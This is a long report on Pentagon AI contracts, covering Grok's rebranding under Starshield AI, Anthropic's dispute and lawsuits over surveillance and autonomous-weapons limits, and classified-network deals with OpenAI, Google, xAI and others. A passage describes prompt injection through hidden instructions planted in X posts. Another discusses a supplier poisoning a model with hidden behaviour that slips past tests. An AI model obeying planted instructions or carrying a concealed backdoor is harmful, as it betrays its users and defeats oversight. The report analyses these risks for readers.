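When Grok arrived, the Pentagon credited it to Starshield AI, a name that appeared in neither the 2025 award notice nor the December announcement. The change followed SpaceX's purchase of xAI. SpaceX and xAI's holding company signed the *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) on January 31, less than three weeks after Hegseth's speech. By mid-February, xAI was a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

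SpaceX already used the name Starshield for its government satellite business. SpaceX's *Starshield* describes that business as a secure counterpart to Starlink, the company's internet service. "Starshield AI" evidently extends the brand to Grok. xAI's commercial name has changed separately.

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| AIQ Phase LLC | Recipient of the July 2025 agreement |
| xAI | The company that built Grok, which SpaceX bought in early 2026 |
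| SpaceXAI | xAI's name from July 2026 |
| Starshield AI | Supplier of Grok for Government in the Pentagon's August 2026 announcement |
| SpaceXSI | The new name that Musk announced for SpaceXAI in October 2026 |

xAI officially changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). The company rebranded again in October after Trump called for replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026).

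A merger of parent companies does not normally change who holds a subsidiary's contracts. If xAI owned AIQ Phase, SpaceX acquired it in the merger, and AIQ Phase still holds the agreement unless the Pentagon has agreed to a transfer. Starshield AI may be AIQ Phase under a new name, or it may be a different company in the same group. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* favors the first explanation, since it says the launch came more than a year after the Pentagon signed a contract with Starshield AI, and only the AIQ Phase agreement is that old. But the newspaper may have used the current name for the supplier, and HigherGov's copy of the award record dates from August 2025, before the merger, so it would not show any later change.

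Musk kept control, whichever company holds the agreement. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public in 2026, he would hold more than half the voting power.

It is also unclear whether the July 2025 agreement covers Grok on GenAI.mil. The December deal could be an addition to that agreement, a separate contract, or an order under xAI's 42-cent OneGov offer. The Pentagon did not announce a price.

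### What Grok for Government does

Personnel can choose among three modes: "auto", "fast" and "expert". *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) also lists projects that persist between sessions, configurable workspaces and reusable "playbooks". The Pentagon suggested using the tool for supply chains and for market research before a purchase. It promised "immediate productivity gains", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*.

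A contracting officer looking for suppliers of portable generators, for example, could write a playbook telling Grok to list companies that make generators of the right power, compare their prices and delivery times, and mark any figure without a source. A colleague buying water pumps later could run the same steps with a new specification. Fast mode would presumably suit a quick check of one supplier's delivery time, while expert mode would take longer over the full comparison. Users can do something similar with a custom GPT in ChatGPT or an agent in Gemini.

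Grok's most distinctive feature would be access to X. In December the Pentagon promised "real‑time global insights" from the network and "a decisive information advantage". Blaze Media pointed out that the Pentagon did not indicate what those insights would include. Jamison's account of the August launch does not list the feature, so it may not have arrived with the rest of the service.

Live posts could help with some unclassified work. If an earthquake closes a port, people nearby may post pictures before any official notice appears, and a logistics officer could start looking for another route. But the pictures may be old or deliberately misleading, and a group with many accounts could make a false report look well supported.

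Posts on X would also give attackers an easier way to try prompt injection. To reach Gemini through the web, an attacker needs a page in Google's index, but anyone with an X account can publish hidden instructions in seconds and fill the post with terms that military users are likely to search for. The searches could also be sensitive, since repeated questions about one port might reveal where a unit plans to go. The risk depends on whether Grok searches a copy of X inside the Pentagon's protected environment or sends each query to X, which the Pentagon's announcement did not cover.

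### Security approval and data terms

Grok has the same Level 5 approval as Gemini and ChatGPT, but xAI has not publicly matched Google's and OpenAI's promises not to train their public models on the Pentagon's data. It made no such commitment when it announced its government products in July 2025, and none is public for Grok on GenAI.mil. The unpublished agreement may contain one, and Level 5 rules restrict where the data can go. Whether xAI may train on users' prompts was one of Warren's original questions.

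### The ideological-neutrality rule

Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025, nine days after the award, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, though a model may give such an answer when a user asks for one. That October, the online journal Tech Policy Press published an argument that the government's use of Grok violates this policy. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, published by SOAA, an association for special operations forces, quotes the journal's charge that deploying a biased system "undermines both the letter and the spirit" of the policy.

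Grok's praise of Hitler is strong evidence that the model failed to be truthful and neutral that week, but weaker evidence of deliberate bias, since xAI deleted the posts and said it had fixed the cause. Musk's marketing is more relevant to intent. According to Warren's office, he has promoted Grok as a chatbot that rejects politically correct standards and asked X users to help train it, and some responded with conspiracy theories. A company that adjusts its model to correct what its owner sees as political bias in other chatbots may be building in its own judgment.

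xAI's side presents the same history as a virtue. Miller called Grok the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government", using the order's own standard nine days before Trump signed it. The General Services Administration told Mathews that it welcomed all American companies that accept its terms. Neither statement offers test results, and avoiding political correctness does not make an answer accurate.

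The timing gives the Pentagon a partial defense. The order mainly covered future contracts and called for agencies to revise existing ones where practicable, so it could not have barred the July award. But the December agreement came after the order. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, though a website for office work may not qualify.

Whether Grok for Government breaks the rule depends on the version the Pentagon uses, which may have different instructions from the one on X. Testers could ask every model on GenAI.mil the same contested factual and political questions, repeat them after each update, and check whether the answers consistently lean one way. The Pentagon has not published such a test for any of the models.

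## Anthropic's agreement and the dispute that kept Claude off the platform

Claude was the only one of the four companies' models that never reached GenAI.mil, because Anthropic would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Security approval was not the obstacle. The Pentagon and GSA authorized Claude for Level 5 work in June 2025, a month before Anthropic's award, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Level 5 approval may therefore explain why Gemini arrived before ChatGPT and Grok, but not why it arrived before Claude.

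Much of what is public about the talks comes from that order, in which Judge Rita Lin described emails, memos and sworn statements the two sides had filed. Lin ruled largely for Anthropic, but took most of the history from undisputed facts.

### What Anthropic agreed to build

When it won its $200 million agreement, Anthropic announced that it would help Pentagon offices find where frontier AI could be most useful, then build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's material. Anthropic would also help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and would exchange performance data and feedback with the Pentagon. It planned to use Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, and an approved version of Claude for Enterprise, its product for businesses.

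In August 2025, Heidy Khlaaf warned that outsiders could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. The plan to fine-tune makes her warning more relevant. Anthropic did not specify which data it would use or who would control the resulting models.

Claude already had a larger military role under a different arrangement. Defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. The best known of those companies is Palantir, which built Claude into software on classified networks. Palantir held the Pentagon contract, and Anthropic supplied Palantir. In its announcement, Anthropic treated this as existing work, separate from the new agreement. So reports that the military used Claude in an operation are not evidence that the $200 million agreement paid for it.

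A usage policy looser than the public one governed the military's use of Claude Gov. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits through the software. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and Claude Gov's only monitoring tool could not block anything and recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read.

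### The talks over GenAI.mil

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The clause would have applied well beyond the website, including to companies such as Palantir. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

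Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. GenAI.mil listed Claude among the models coming soon when it opened on December 9, but the two sides had not agreed on terms.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo requiring "any lawful use" language in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The Pentagon had already presented this standard to Anthropic the previous fall, although the memo is often taken as its origin. The memo turned a negotiating position into a rule for the whole department, which left Michael less room to agree to an exception.

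Amodei explained the two limits at length in an email on January 15. He presented them as a judgment about how the models behave and fail, not as "second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The argument became public over the next month. Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. Anonymous officials gave reporters the Pentagon's side. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cited a source who said senior defense officials had long been unhappy with the company and welcomed the chance to "pick a public fight".

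### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control. Officers answer to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the laws, while nobody elected Anthropic. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official also argued on practical grounds that Anthropic's two categories had considerable gray areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

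It can be unclear whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Suppose a gun that protects a base picks out an approaching boat and fires unless an officer objects within ten seconds. One lawyer might call the gun fully autonomous because it can fire without anyone's approval, and another might disagree because an officer can stop it, but the unit needs an answer before the boat arrives.

Michael's strongest evidence came from a meeting on December 4. In a sworn statement, he recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael described this as an "approval role" in military decisions. Lin read the same exchange as an offer to relax the policy, since a limit with exceptions is looser than one without. Both readings are fair, because Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer who needed the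 exception would still have had to wait for the company to respond.

Hegseth's word "veto" overstates Anthropic's power. If the Pentagon had broken the policy, Anthropic could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but it could not have stopped the Pentagon from using the model it already had. A model can also refuse a task because of its training, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the commercial version of Claude. Lin cited no evidence that a refusal by Claude Gov had disrupted a military operation.

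Anthropic made different arguments for its two limits. On weapons, it believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic is well placed to judge this, but the Pentagon can judge it too, because it tests each Claude model before using it. The two sides could in principle have replaced the ban with a standard that a model had to meet. Models also become more reliable, so this argument supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one. Anthropic's objection was also partly moral, and better test results would not have resolved that part. The company told the court that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

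On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law was not written to address. The Constitution restricts searches, and federal law generally requires a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States. But the Pentagon can already gather a great deal of information on people, from social media posts to concealed carry permits, according to Axios. Until recently, the time needed to read it all limited how anyone could use it. If an analyst needs ten minutes to build a profile of one person, profiling a million people would take that analyst about 83 years of full-time work. Many copies of a model working in parallel could do it in days, and the Pentagon might still have obtained every record legally.

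This is the better of Anthropic's two arguments, because "all lawful uses" offers little protection where the law has a gap. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should close the gap and that a company's contract is a poor substitute for a statute. A contract protects people only from one company's model, and the Pentagon can buy another. But a contract takes far less time to write than a statute, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted one.

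Existing rules also restrict autonomous weapons projects without banning them, Breaking Defense reported, and a department can change its own policies. A promise to obey the law therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will approve every shot.

The Pentagon's own conduct suggests that a supplier may attach conditions. The department used Claude for about two years under the limits it later called intolerable, and its June 2025 agreement with OpenAI also required it to follow that company's usage policies. The Pentagon is equally free to refuse a supplier's terms and go elsewhere, and Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

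Switching to another supplier would take months. Michael later told reporters that "one of the mistakes" was that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A supplier that the military can't quickly replace has more bargaining power than its contract gives it, which is a good reason to sign up more suppliers but a much weaker reason to declare the existing one a danger to national security.

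### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

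These threats fit together badly, since one would treat Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to lose.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

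News reports date the designation to both February and March because Hegseth announced it before he completed the paperwork. Michael's office sent a four-page risk memo on March 2, the first business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it on March 4. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days (by September 1).

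On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memo.

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that section, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in the federal district court in San Francisco, its home city. The other law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has to sue in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

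| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Anthropic filed | March 9, 2026 | March 9, 2026 |
| Interim ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and both directives | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
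| Later steps | Permanent injunction | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

Lin's interim order in March restored the situation as it was on February 27, before Trump's post. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the department from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

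The D.C. Circuit weighed the interim question differently and denied Anthropic's request for a stay. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains important technology during the war with Iran. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrongly called the denial a "stay" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

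From April to August, one court had blocked a designation while another had left a similar one in force. Headlines saying that Anthropic had "won" or "lost" were each correct about one of the two cases.

### Why Lin ruled against the government

On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, meaning it won without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She based the decision on the First Amendment, the Fifth Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

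The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found that motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo tied the growing risk to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

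The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Its lawyers argued that a company that quietly refused the same terms would have posed the same risk. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract permitted. Lin reasoned that if this were true, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

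Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence against this part of the ruling. On February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, he made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term. That looks more like pressure to sign than punishment for speaking. But the news coverage had begun weeks earlier, and pressure to sign doesn't explain why Hegseth later forbade every military contractor from dealing with the company. The rest of Lin's decision also stands whichever motive mattered more.

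The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes certain interests away. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work, and the government had publicly labeled it a threat. Lin held that Anthropic was therefore entitled to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless there was an emergency, and the government had shown none.

A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memo was wrong about how Claude works. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". But Anthropic said in sworn statements, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model after delivering it. The model doesn't change on its own. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

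The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. This argument is harder to dismiss, because testers can try only a small share of the possible prompts, and a company might well get a hidden harmful behavior past ordinary tests. But as Lin pointed out, the same is true of any supplier of such software. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only their claim that they could not trust Anthropic.

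The Pentagon's evidence for distrusting Anthropic was weak. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything the executive had done to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

Lin also found that the designation did not fit section 3252. Under that law, the danger must come from an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. She read this as covering secret attacks, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The government's lawyers also admitted that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

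The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he did not discuss any in his letters to the committees, even the obvious option of no longer buying Claude. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that reorganizations had given his office this responsibility for AI, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

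Lin concluded from these failures, the speed of the paperwork and Michael's friendly email that the stated reasons were a pretext. She also noted that the government had kept working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaborating on Mythos, a newer, more powerful model that Anthropic was sharing with selected organizations to help them secure software.

Lin ruled partly in Anthropic's favor. She canceled the section 3252 designation and approved a permanent injunction, but she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and cleared several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and even a complete victory in this case would not have put Claude on GenAI.mil.

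### The D.C. Circuit's opposite conclusion

The argument in Washington on May 19 had suggested a different outcome. Two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of the technology. Lin had treated the opacity of all such models as a reason not to single out Anthropic, but Katsas and Rao thought it helped to explain why the Pentagon might want a supplier it trusted.

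On September 25 the court upheld the section 4713 designation. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to the Clearinghouse, Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution.

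Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a risk. That argument would support the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement between the courts. Anthropic raised free speech and fair procedure in both cases, and one court found violations where the other found none. A district judge in California does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, so both rulings can stand for now. The Ninth Circuit may have to decide which view of the Constitution is right. The government's appeal of the March order there was due to stay paused only until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the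 August decision too, but it is unclear whether it has appealed.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Full courts grant few such requests, though a split panel and a conflicting decision elsewhere improve the odds. The section 4713 designation still restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Unless a court overturns the designation, it is enough to keep Claude off GenAI.mil regardless of the outcome in San Francisco.

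### What became of the $200 million agreement

The Pentagon had apparently not terminated the agreement by the summer of 2026. The Clearinghouse reports that the department "canceled its contracts with Anthropic" after the designation, and Fortune wrote in 2026 of an "apparent cancellation". But the government's lawyers, arguing against a permanent injunction, said that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin accepted the point and credited her March order with preserving them. The government knows which contracts it has ended, so its statement is the better evidence, although its lawyers were referring to federal contracts in general and did not name the CDAO's agreement.

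The amount on record is still the $1,999,998 that the Pentagon committed at signing. How much of it Anthropic has received is not public. HigherGov's copy of the record predates the dispute, so it would not show a termination.

The Pentagon can end the work without terminating the agreement by ordering nothing more before it expires in July 2027. New prototypes based on Claude were very unlikely in any case, because the department was removing Anthropic's products from its systems. The dispute probably cost Anthropic far more outside this agreement. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it about the measures.

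Anthropic's business with civilian agencies recovered sooner. GSA removed Claude from its USAi testing site on the day of Trump's post, but by October the agency was announcing a new discount on Anthropic's products for federal agencies.

### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, warned in March that even starting to replace Claude in operations against Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Engineers had to remove each connection separately, and any replacement needed its own security approval before it could be used on a classified system. One expert told Scientific American that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The magazine added that each model makes different mistakes,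 so people who had learned to catch Claude's would have to learn to catch the new model's.

The Pentagon missed the September 1 deadline. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that analysts use to sort and examine intelligence, had switched "months ago". Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer also gave September 30 as the target.

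The removal seems to have finished close to that date. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, cites an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. That would be about a month later than originally scheduled.

Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. But he had led the break with Anthropic, and he offered no test results. A newer ChatGPT would also have an advantage over whatever version of Claude it replaced. His remarks suggest that the replacements worked, but they are weaker evidence that the replacements were better than Claude.

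The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, may be an exception to the removal. According to news reports cited by Lin, the agency began using Mythos in April, about a month after the order to remove Anthropic's products from every Pentagon system. If the BBC's account covers the whole department, the agency has since stopped. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed that.

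## The 2026 agreements for classified networks

GenAI.mil handles nothing more sensitive than controlled unclassified information. To put AI models on secret and top-secret networks, the Pentagon made further deals in 2026, with xAI and OpenAI in February, Google in April, and a larger group announced on May 1. These deals have their own terms, but at least two amend older contracts. OpenAI's amends its $200 million prototype agreement of June 2025, and Google's probably amends the similar agreement it signed that July.

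The best evidence for this comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit brought by the news site The Intercept. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted.

### xAI and OpenAI in February

xAI signed first. On February 23 a defense official confirmed the deal to the news site Axios. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), Claude had until then been the only model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. The Intercept describes xAI's deal as a follow-up to its 2025 agreement, but the government had not yet released the document by September, so its legal form is unconfirmed.

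An Axios source said that day that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI signed four days later, within hours of Hegseth's announcement that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI opposed the designation and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI lab.

The document OpenAI signed on February 27 is an updated version of its prototype agreement. This is consistent with an OpenAI spokesperson's statement earlier that month that any use beyond GenAI.mil would need a new or modified agreement. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) also reports that OpenAI accepted an earlier amendment, P00003, on February 6. Three days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil.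 The timing suggests that the prototype agreement may also cover ChatGPT Mil, though The Intercept does not connect the two.

Amending the agreement spared the Pentagon the written finding and notice to Congress that a large follow-on production contract requires. But whatever the contract calls it, a model that military staff use every day on classified networks is hard to describe as a trial.

### Google in April

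Google signed its deal at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon and that the deal included API access for the Pentagon's own software. The spokesperson did not say which contract, but it was most likely the July 2025 agreement, because The Intercept describes the deal as applying the tools Google had been developing since that summer to classified networks.

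### The eight companies announced on May 1

The May 1 group has eight members: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reports that list seven follow the Pentagon's first announcement that morning. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists all eight. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) counts six, leaving out Oracle and Google, whose deal the newspaper had covered earlier that week.

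Three of the eight companies had already signed classified deals, counting SpaceX, the new owner of xAI and Grok. Emil Michael told CNBC that relying on a single partner had been "irresponsible" and that he wanted both open-source and proprietary models, along with infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

Reflection, founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers, was the least obvious choice. It had not yet announced a commercial product (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had picked a company that had yet to release a model publicly, and what criteria it had used. Michael's interest in open-source suppliers may explain the choice, but the Pentagon gave no criteria in its announcement.

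A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the listed companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details, so a listed company's models were not necessarily running yet. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish whether all eight had the necessary security authorization.

### Impact Levels 6 and 7

The Pentagon said the eight companies would deploy their products on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, but its release did not define either level. According to DefenseScoop, Level 6 allows secret information and Level 7 is for more sensitive material, including top secret. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 "a semi-official term", which helps explain why descriptions of it vary. For example, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) refers only to "highly restricted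 data".

Martin (2026) wrote in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that Levels 6 and 7 both stop at secret. That is right for Level 6, but if it were also true of Level 7, a separate level would have little purpose. An officer planning a secret troop movement could work at Level 6, while an analyst reading top-secret intelligence would need Level 7.

### How the companies' terms compare

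OpenAI published excerpts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google did not, and most of what is public about its terms comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Reuters said it could not verify that report, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post. xAI's terms are almost entirely unknown.

| | OpenAI | Google (as reported) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
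| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added March 2) | No domestic mass surveillance, phrased as "should not" | No limit reported |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | None without appropriate human oversight, phrased as "should not" | No limit reported |
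| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help change them at the government's request | Not public |
| Company staff | Cleared engineers work with the military, with safety researchers "in the loop" | No oversight role reported | Not public |

The OpenAI and Google agreements differ most in who controls the filters. OpenAI says it runs its own "safety stack", the software around a model that checks users' requests and the model's answers. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its settings when the government asks. If Gemini refused to help an officer rank targets for an air strike, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen the filter responsible. Google would have to help under the reported terms, while OpenAI could decline to make the same change.

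OpenAI's and Google's clauses also differ in wording. Lawyers usually read "shall not" in a contract as an obligation and "should not" as a statement of what the parties hope for. OpenAI's surveillance clause uses "shall not". Tom's Hardware reports that under Google's clause, its system "shouldn't" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, Google's clause would accept mass surveillance under human supervision.

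The Google agreement also reportedly gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. In response to such criticism, a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the "consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson repeated the disputed wording without explaining how Google would enforce it.

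The government completely redacted the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight role, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified agreements.

### What OpenAI's weapons clause adds to existing law

OpenAI presents a ban on directing autonomous weapons as one of its red lines, but the clause it published bars its system from independently directing them only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out in July. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets the department decide what is appropriate.

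The Pentagon could also change its policy. OpenAI says this would make no difference, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), a legal analysis published by the AI research lab Answer.AI, disagrees. It argues from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the Pentagon uses the system, so a change in the law would change what the contract allows.

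The published wording gives OpenAI some support, but only on testing. One sentence requires tests of AI in autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09 and gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, which looks like an attempt to fix a particular version. The sentence on human control has no date. If the Pentagon later issued a looser directive, OpenAI would have a fairly good argument that the old testing rules still applied, but a weaker one for the old rules on human control.

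Lawfare, a site on national security law, is more cautious and says outsiders can't judge how the freeze works without seeing the full agreement. It also argues that when limits are defined by reference to other rules, the Pentagon gets to interpret those limits because the government controls the rules.

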